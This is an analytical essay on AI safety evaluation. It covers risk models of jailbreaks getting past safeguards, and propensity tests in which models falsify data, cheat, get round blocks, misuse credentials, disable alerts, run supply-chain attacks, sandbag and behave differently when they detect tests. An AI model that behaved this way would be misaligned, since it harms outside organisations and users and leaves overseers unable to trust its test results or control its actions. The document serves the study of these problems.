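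Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs by working through increasingly severe levels of it. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, the probability of reaching the fourth level is 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long replies. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

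Testers who do find failures can also estimate how likely they are to encounter a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates upper bounds on that probability and tests them on random samples from 4,961 coding sessions. Attackers' choices are not random samples, so these bounds are easier to apply to accidental failures than to misuse.

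### What has to come from elsewhere

With a few thousand varied trials, a developer can show that failures are uncommon among inputs like those it tested. A claim that no attacker will succeed also depends on how many people will try, whether they will use methods like the testers', and how quickly the developer will notice a successful attack. The developer can't learn any of these things from more clean trials of the same kind.

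Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being near-perfect. In 1993, when they wrote, guidelines for British nuclear power stations did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers had to get the rest of the required safety from separate protective systems. An AI developer can similarly limit who has access to a model and watch for attackers who need many successful answers. A bound of 1 in 1,000 on the model's failure rate may then be low enough, provided the developer has evidence that those measures work.

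## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A red team might report that an attacker needs 60 extra days to get everything they want past a model's safeguards. Whether 60 days is enough depends on how patient attackers are, how many there are, and how much they could do without the model. In their plan for testing safeguards against novices, Clymer and colleagues combine these factors with the red team's result in a calculation they call an uplift model. It estimates the expected harm per year, which the developer can compare with a limit it set in advance. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, regards this as one possible way to get from test results to a release decision.

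### The equations

The calculation needs seven inputs, and the red team supplies only the last.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts to cause the harm each year | Expert judgment |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| f(t) | How likely someone is to invest a total time t in an attempt | Expert judgment |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after investing time t with no AI assistant | Expert judgment |
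| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Expert judgment, informed by capability evaluations |
| Q | Dangerous requests per day that a novice would make to that assistant | Expert judgment, informed by capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Tests of the safeguards |

The developer first works out the risk if nobody releases the assistant:

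> R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The chance that an attempt succeeds is the sum, over every length of time someone might spend on it, of the chance that they spend that long times the chance that it is enough. The risk estimate is that sum times the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

The risk with the protected assistant has the same form but uses a different success curve, p_post. The uplift is the difference between the two risks:

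> R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
>
> Uplift = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's equation for R(none) contains p_pre but should contain p_none, according to the paper's definitions. Anyone who used the equation as printed would compare the protected assistant with an unprotected one, so almost any safeguard would make the release appear to reduce the danger.

The red team's result enters through p_post:

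> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker makes r requests in r/Q days and reaches a certain chance of success. Safeguards add E(r) days to the time the attacker needs to reach that same chance.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20 people a year attempt some large-scale harm. The time they are willing to invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so many give up early and a few carry on for months. Nobody can succeed before completing a required number of days of work, and 5% of those who complete it succeed. All these figures are invented. (For simplicity, they include people who quit within two weeks, whom Clymer and colleagues would not count as making an attempt.)

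The chance that someone persists for at least d days is e^(−d/30). Expected successes per year are therefore 20 × 0.05 × e^(−d/30).

| Situation | Days required | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 0.13% | 0.001 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 51% | 0.51 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 7% | 0.07 |
| Assistant with safeguards, after a universal jailbreak | 21 | 50% | 0.50 |

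The safeguards prevent about 86% of the successes that the unprotected assistant would allow. The protected assistant still adds about 0.068 successes a year, or one every 15 years. If an attacker makes three requests a day, 20 days of work involve 60 requests, so the safeguards add about one day per request. A universal jailbreak replaces all of that extra time with a single day's work, which removes nearly all of the safeguards' benefit.

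E(r) is a distribution because testers differ in skill, and replacing it with an average can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all attackers get past the safeguards immediately and the other half need 120 extra days. The average delay is still 60 days, but expected successes rise from 0.07 to 0.26 a year, and almost all of them come from the skilled half.

### How much depends on guesses

Nobody can survey future attackers, so the distribution of time they will spend is largely a guess. Suppose each success would cause $10 billion in damage, and the developer's limit is $1 billion a year in expected extra damage. With the same red-team result, the protected assistant adds about $180 million a year if attackers spend a mean of 20 days, about $680 million if they spend 30, and about $1.6 billion, which exceeds the limit, if they spend 45.

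The other guesses widen the range further. If the number of attempts could be from 10 to 40 a year, and the success rate among those who finish from 2% to 10%, expected successes with safeguards range from about 0.004 to 0.68 a year, or from one in 270 years to two every three years. Further red-teaming would not narrow that range.

Experts' guesses can also be biased. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overestimates a risk because it is widely discussed or because a prominent failure happened recently.

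Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they generally think an uncertain model is more helpful than none. Developers can choose cautious values for the inputs, but doing so for every input may lead to repeated false alarms that burden companies.

Some results are clear without the full calculation. In the example, the unprotected assistant saves an attacker 180 days. If the safeguards added more than 180 days, the attacker would do better without the assistant. The equations would then give a negative uplift, because they assume the attacker keeps using the assistant. In practice the attacker could stop using it, so a developer should treat such a result as roughly zero.

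### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The figures so far are for a year in which conditions stay the same. To see what happens when conditions change, Clymer and colleagues simulate many releases in which attempts begin at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace.

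Risk rises gradually after the jailbreak because attackers still have work to do, and it eventually levels off. In the simulation the paper illustrates, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit.

The hypothetical developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and commits to fixing any dangerous weakness within one month of finding it. It can improve the safeguards or, if that doesn't work, restrict access to the assistant. With a three-month delay, it would have about two months to find the problem and one to fix it.

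The three months depend on the simulation's example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary, so neither period is a general safety margin. The published pseudo-code seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the illustrated simulation used the same code, it overstated the risk, and the delay under those settings should be longer than three months.

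With the worked example's figures, a month would be too slow, because someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could finish in 21 days, and people who had started earlier might finish sooner. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when, although a widely publicised one might well lead more people to try.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably could not respond in time to prevent harms that need only a few days of help from a model, and they leave this as an open problem. It matters most for cyberattacks, where a model may be able to do much of the work itself. When harm can happen this quickly, the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold from the start, or that dangerous users can't reach the capability at all.

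### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt. This stops being true if an assistant can do most of the work quickly, and the calculation would then miss the fastest attackers altogether.
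2. The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time. A capable assistant may encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. If attempts rose from 20 to 40, expected successes with safeguards would double to 0.14 a year.
3. Attempts are independent. Attackers who share a jailbreak may succeed together. Even if the average number of successes stayed the same, a year with several of them would become more likely.
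4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. It might also help attackers cause more damage, or raise the share of finished attempts that succeed. If that share rose from 5% to 10%, the risk with the assistant would double.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. A sensible attacker would skip the requests that the safeguards block best and look for those answers elsewhere, so the required time could be well below 80 days.
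6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number high to be cautious.

A high estimate of the number of requests is cautious in the red-team exercise, because it lets testers use a jailbreak more times before the developer repairs the safeguards. But in the equation for p_post, overestimating the number makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. If attackers needed one answer a day rather than three, 20 days of work would involve only 20 requests. At one extra day per request, the safeguards would add 20 days instead of 60, and expected successes would rise from 0.07 to 0.26 a year.

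### Risk models that start from the harm

Other researchers begin with the harm that criminals already cause and estimate how much AI adds. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate harm by multiplying how often attacks are attempted, the chance that every necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They prefer numbers partly because numerical predictions are easier to disprove. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses don't change, the model needs revising. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to disprove. They acknowledge that such models are hard to validate because there is still very little data on harm caused with AI.

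An early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered a single step. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would manage to develop and deploy malware, given the hardest security puzzle its AI model could solve. Without AI, the chance was taken to be 25%. The researchers meant the resulting curve to show a general trend rather than precise probabilities.

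*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the others, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. They then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw values from the estimated ranges and multiply them to produce a spread of possible losses.

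In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios, which is a reason to doubt any calculation in which AI's only effect is to save time.

The human experts' estimates varied widely, and much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they had received, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

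In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which by itself lowered the average, so at least part of the fall may reflect the estimation method. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the cyber study's exact numbers.

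The study also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Its results can therefore help estimate what the risk would be without safeguards, but not how much of that risk a particular set of safeguards removes.

### Putting a price on release conditions

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do include safeguards. They divide about $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack, estimate how much AI adds to each, and then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, they get these central estimates:

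| Release condition | Expected extra damage a year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Open to the public online | $67.9 billion |
| Open to the public online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The table's risk reductions, about 42% from safety filters and more than 99% from vetting customers, are starting guesses that nobody measured. Anterola and colleagues call these guesses of theirs "uncited author priors" and present them as targets for auditors to check.

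The capability test has limited influence on the total, most of which comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, email fraud and common malware. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed every step in 6 of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues use that 60% as the success rate for extra attacks on large companies. If the model had never completed the attack, their estimate for public access would still have been $49.9 billion. The central estimate assumes no benefit to defenders, though AI may also help them against high-volume crimes. If defenders could cancel 75% of the added harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

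The 60% figure is in doubt. When Anterola and colleagues multiply separate estimates for each stage of the same kind of attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They don't resolve the disagreement. Using the lower figure would reduce the $67.9 billion total only to about $52 billion, so someone who looked only at the total could miss a large error in the most technical part of the calculation.

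The three approaches also disagree about how AI increases harm.

| | Does AI change the number of attacks? | Does AI help with attacks that would have happened anyway? | How do safeguards enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | No | Yes, by saving time | As a delay measured by a red team |
| Murray and colleagues, cyber study | Yes | Yes, through success rates and damage | They don't, because attackers have full access |
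| Anterola and colleagues | Yes | Not in the main calculation | As the researchers' own estimates for each release condition |

The omission in the last row could be large. Anterola and colleagues attribute $12 billion a year to extra ransomware attacks on large companies. They start from 50,000 existing attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each. If AI raised the success rate of those existing attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion a year.

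### Biology, and what a developer can conclude

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biological weapons. Records of cybercrime attacks and losses can correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Existing tests don't fill the gap, because none combines wide validation, coverage of every stage of an attack and enough remaining difficulty to distinguish between the best models. A developer using the uplift model for biology would need the same missing quantities, which correspond to a, D and p_none.

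It could still use the calculation to compare two sets of safeguards under the same guesses. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both results equally, so they don't affect which set has the lower estimated risk or the ratio between the two estimates. How much better one set looks still depends on how patient attackers are assumed to be.

Deciding whether the risk is below an absolute limit is harder, and a developer should make that claim only if it holds across the plausible range of inputs. Anterola and colleagues do something similar when they confine their strong claims to public access, for which the estimate stays above $1 billion a year whether they start from $100 billion of existing cybercrime or $1 trillion. (They chose $1 billion as a rough reference point. Californian law uses the same figure for damage from a single incident, so exceeding it over a year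 doesn't mean that any one attack would reach the legal threshold.)

The estimate for vetted customers is below $1 billion across the same range, but it depends on a guess about the effect of vetting. By the central estimate, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Auditors would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts and how well the remaining safeguards resist jailbreaks.

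## Testing whether the model itself would act harmfully

To assess the danger from a model's own conduct rather than a customer's, a developer has to study the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do of its own accord rather than what it can do. In 2026, models being tested at two AI companies and a government institute took hostile action against real organisations without being asked.

### Why propensity is harder to test than capability

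Testers can push a model as hard as they like when measuring its capabilities, but not when measuring its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. Hubinger pointed out that if testers make a model misbehave, they learn nothing about what it would have done otherwise. They can only build a situation, let the model choose, and record what happens.

The result of such a test depends on the situation it presents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When a few sentences in the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. No developer can test every wording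 that customers will use.

A capable model may also work out that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that, despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

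A safe model is likely to behave well in a test, but so is a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it. A clean result helps to tell them apart only if the deceptive model sometimes fails to notice the test. As an invented example, suppose the deceptive model misbehaves half the time when it thinks nobody is testing it. If it fails to notice one test in ten, each test has a 5% chance of exposing it, and 100 independent tests have a more than 99% chance. If it fails to notice only one test in a thousand, 100 independent tests have about a 5% chance. The chances are probably lower with real tests, because testers often build many of them with the same software, and a clue that lets the model recognize one may let it recognize the rest.

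### The anti-scheming study

Most propensity tests are staged scenarios in which misbehaving would help the model finish its task or reach some other goal. Apollo Research and OpenAI used such scenarios in 2025 to study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They measured how often OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions before and after training with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Evaluations*, a secondary source with a machine-written summary.

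Some of the thirtyfold improvement might have come from the model getting better at noticing tests rather than becoming more honest. Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training also at least doubled evaluation awareness, measured by how often the model's reasoning mentioned that someone might be evaluating it. This happened even though the researchers had removed training examples that contained such reasoning.

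The researchers checked this by editing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Covert behaviour increased when they deleted passages that mentioned an evaluation, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them. Awareness of being evaluated therefore caused some of the good behaviour, but not all of it. Hobbhahn suggests the effect may be partial because the model has several conflicting aims, or because deleting the visible words leaves the awareness itself in place.

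They also compared early and late versions of a larger experimental model from a single reinforcement learning run. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, and the late version also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. Hobbhahn attributes the rise in awareness to training for capability rather than alignment, so a developer could get a test-aware model without training it on safety scenarios. He points out that when 20% of results show awareness, nobody knows how far to trust the other 80%, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

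### Staged tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a broader set of scenarios, and its system card compares the results with those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. All the tests in the table ran without the safeguards that normally surround the models.

| Scenario | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model has just blocked an action as unsafe | Retrying the action or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
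| A warning or denied-access message stands in the way | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking challenge with an easier target planted outside the assigned task | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains instructions to act improperly | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | Unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data | 18.8% | 3.4% |

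OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. OpenAI built the hacking test after the Hugging Face incident, which involved similar challenges. It says it did not build training exercises to match, though its training penalises cheating in general. These precautions count against the simplest explanation for the improvement, that Astra had seen the tests.

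These results don't rule out that Astra recognised it was being tested. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found references to being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. This rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo concluded that, with this much awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero in the hacking test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

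The November 2026 card for the next released version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports a similar combination of results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Thezvi interprets roughly equal scores as a decline, because tests become more misleading as models become more aware of being tested. The newer model's scores do seem to be weaker evidence of good behavior, but that doesn't show that its behavior got worse.

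### Awareness can make a model look worse

Models can behave worse when they notice a test, according to research by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers compared six models' behaviour in the test with warnings and denied access to their behaviour in comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

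The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. This may be because a model that expects such instructions treats a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

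An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also cheated far less than other models on peralice's wider benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

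A developer therefore has to measure how awareness of being tested affects the model's score on each test, for example by running the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal it is a test. The developer can't correct a score by assuming that this awareness always makes the model look safer.

### Building tests that models don't recognise

Another approach is to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. The UK AI Security Institute built a tool that imitates real working environments and used it to test whether models would sabotage safety research while serving as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed sabotage by four leading models. None of the models could reliably distinguish the simulated sessions from records of real use, which makes the result more convincing than it would be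 if they had recognized the test. However, two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the safety research. Refusing isn't sabotage, but it prevents testers from seeing how the model would have done the work.

To seem realistic, a test may have to match what the model believes. Hobbhahn says that in one scenario, Apollo wanted to tell OpenAI's o4-mini about its successor. The model kept responding that nothing called o4 or o5 existed and that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo rewrote the scenario to match. The work also has to be redone for each generation because, according to Infobae, OpenAI finds that newer models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses and artificial data. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy could make models' awareness of being tested less visible without making it less common.

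### The UK's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, and the results show how hard such tests are to interpret. The Institute based the scenario on real cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so the model could not reach any real system. The Institute also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks.

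Astra's propensity to attack outsiders can't be given as a single percentage, even within one scenario. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the challenge in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before the Institute's own account, reports lower rates for Astra in this scenario: 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

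OpenAI's own hacking test had produced the opposite ranking, with Sol attacking forbidden targets in more than half of runs and Astra in none. Both tests involved very hard security challenges and a tempting target outside the task, yet a developer who had run only one of them would have reached a different conclusion about which model was safer depending on which test it was. One possible reason is that the Institute's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Institute also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models.

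Astra often asked for permission before acting, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead on that basis, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission would have been a useful safeguard if a person had been there to answer.

The Institute names simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had rightly concluded that the targets weren't real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. OpenAI's card adds a reason not to dismiss the result. In earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then took unauthorized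 actions. A model willing to attack targets it believes are fake could likewise attack real ones by mistake.

The results also apply only to the model, not to the whole system. The Institute notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so a developer could still argue that the whole system is safe. That argument would rely on the safeguards to restrain the model as well as its users.

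### Replaying and reviewing real work

OpenAI's simulated deployments avoid much of the artificiality of staged scenarios. Williams and colleagues described the method for chat, and for Astra, OpenAI applied it to agents that use tools. OpenAI had both Astra and Sol replay 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, while a language model imitated the tools' responses. A monitor then read the agents' reasoning and rated any misconduct from 0 to 4.

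A rating of 3 means misconduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received a 3 on 34 tasks (0.063%), and Sol received a 3 on 73 (0.135%). In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra did better than Sol overall, but it searched for credentials more often.

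Neither model received a 4, the rating for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, a run of that length with no 4s is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI says that deployment simulation as a method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios but more often than Sol, which did so in 2.8%. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned it, the gap between them was similar, and Astra had 57% fewer serious ratings than Sol. OpenAI also had Sol compare each simulated session with the original and pick the real one. Sol picked Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, close to but below the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation covered OpenAI employees' coding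 work, which may differ from what customers ask for.

Reviewing actual use involves no simulation, and it has exposed failures that tests missed. In its account of models built for long tasks, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and turned the failures into new tests. When the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. Infobae recounts another internal case, in which an agent turned off security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to include them. Nothing suggests the agent had a hidden aim. OpenAI attributes most misconduct in coding to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

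Tests based on past failures can't find kinds of failure that no model has yet shown, a problem the UK AI Security Institute calls an urgent open question. Reviewers also find misconduct only after it has happened, and they rely heavily on the model's chain of thought. The institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it first. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra covertly tried to do badly on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

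### Audits with a known answer

Nobody can check a verdict about a real model's hidden aims, so some researchers train a model to have a known aim and test whether auditors can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors in the scoring systems used to train AI assistants, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores.

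Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and they found the aim using a mix of searching the data, probing the model's behaviour and examining its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Many outside testers have little more access than that. Apollo, for example, could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5 instead.

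Unlike ordinary propensity tests, an exercise of this kind measures how often auditors miss what they are looking for. The result is encouraging in this case but less so in the 2025 auditing game on sandbagging, where the auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding their ability. How much either result shows about real hidden aims depends on how closely a planted aim resembles one that develops by itself. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents that described the scoring errors outright, and auditors could find those documents by searching the training data. An aim that emerged from millions of rounds of reinforcement learning might leave no such evidence.

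Developers also audit models whose aims they don't know. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats adversarial auditing as one of its main methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misconduct. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Each finding is useful on its own because it shows that a model misbehaved. An audit that found nothing would be evidence of safety only if developers knew how often such audits detect a problem that exists, which they can measure only by planting aims in models.

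### Should developers have to provide interpretability evidence?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model represents internally, and it has produced evidence about test awareness that behaviour alone could not. Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for features (patterns of internal activity linked to particular concepts) that had become more prominent during alignment training. Many of these features concerned fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed some of them, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it represented the situation as artificial, though Hobbhahn says questions about causation remain.

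Anthropic has since included evidence from the model's internals in its audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much the model's internal recognition that it was being tested had shaped its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

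The best reason to require such evidence is that the alternatives are getting weaker. Models recognise more tests, and OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI has written that its results show the need for audits that go beyond the chain of thought. A requirement would also push companies to give outsiders access to model internals, which made a big difference in the hidden-objective exercise. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November 2026, when it agreed to let the interpretability company Goodfire analyse its models' internals, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

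The case against requiring interpretability evidence starts with the fact that researchers haven't agreed on what would count as a pass, a problem Hubinger's understanding-based tests share. The Mythos 5.2 scores illustrate this. Cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's other findings. The scores also come from a judge that interprets another investigator's readings. A label such as "suspicious content" is a researcher's summary of a pattern of activity and may leave out part of what the pattern does. If regulators demanded interpretability evidence today, companies could satisfy them with a reassuring chart that ruled out very little.

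I think the objection defeats a rule that passes a model if its internals look safe, but it has much less force against a narrower rule. The narrower rule could require a developer that cites good behaviour in tests to suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness, repeat the tests and publish how the behaviour changed. The developer could do this without fully understanding the model. If misconduct rose sharply, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, the developer would have to give its original result less weight. If nothing changed, the result would be somewhat stronger, provided the researchers could show that their method works on a model with a planted aim. The rule would also answer cheema's complaint, since it would make developers report the size and direction of the effect.

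### When the test does the harm

Propensity and cyber tests tend to combine the conditions under which a model is most likely to do damage. Testers switch off safeguards, choose almost impossible tasks and let the model work unsupervised for a long time. In several such tests in 2026, the model reached real systems.

| Who was testing | What happened | How the agents reached outsiders |
|---|---|---|
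| OpenAI | Agents in an internal cyber evaluation breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | They broke out of the test environment |
| Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | A misconfiguration left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agents acted against real people and organisations | The Institute had given them internet access |

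UK AISI's own account is the most useful for estimating how often this happens. The Institute had run one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The Institute counted 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took two. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its statement that internet access was deliberate, and finds the outcome entirely unsurprising given that the Institute had also turned off the classifiers.

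These tests had other purposes, but they provided better evidence about whether a model would attack outsiders than most tests designed to measure that. The Institute built its simulated tests of Astra from such cases, and OpenAI built its hacking test from the Hugging Face breach. This doesn't justify running more tests on the open internet, because the people put at risk had never agreed to take part.

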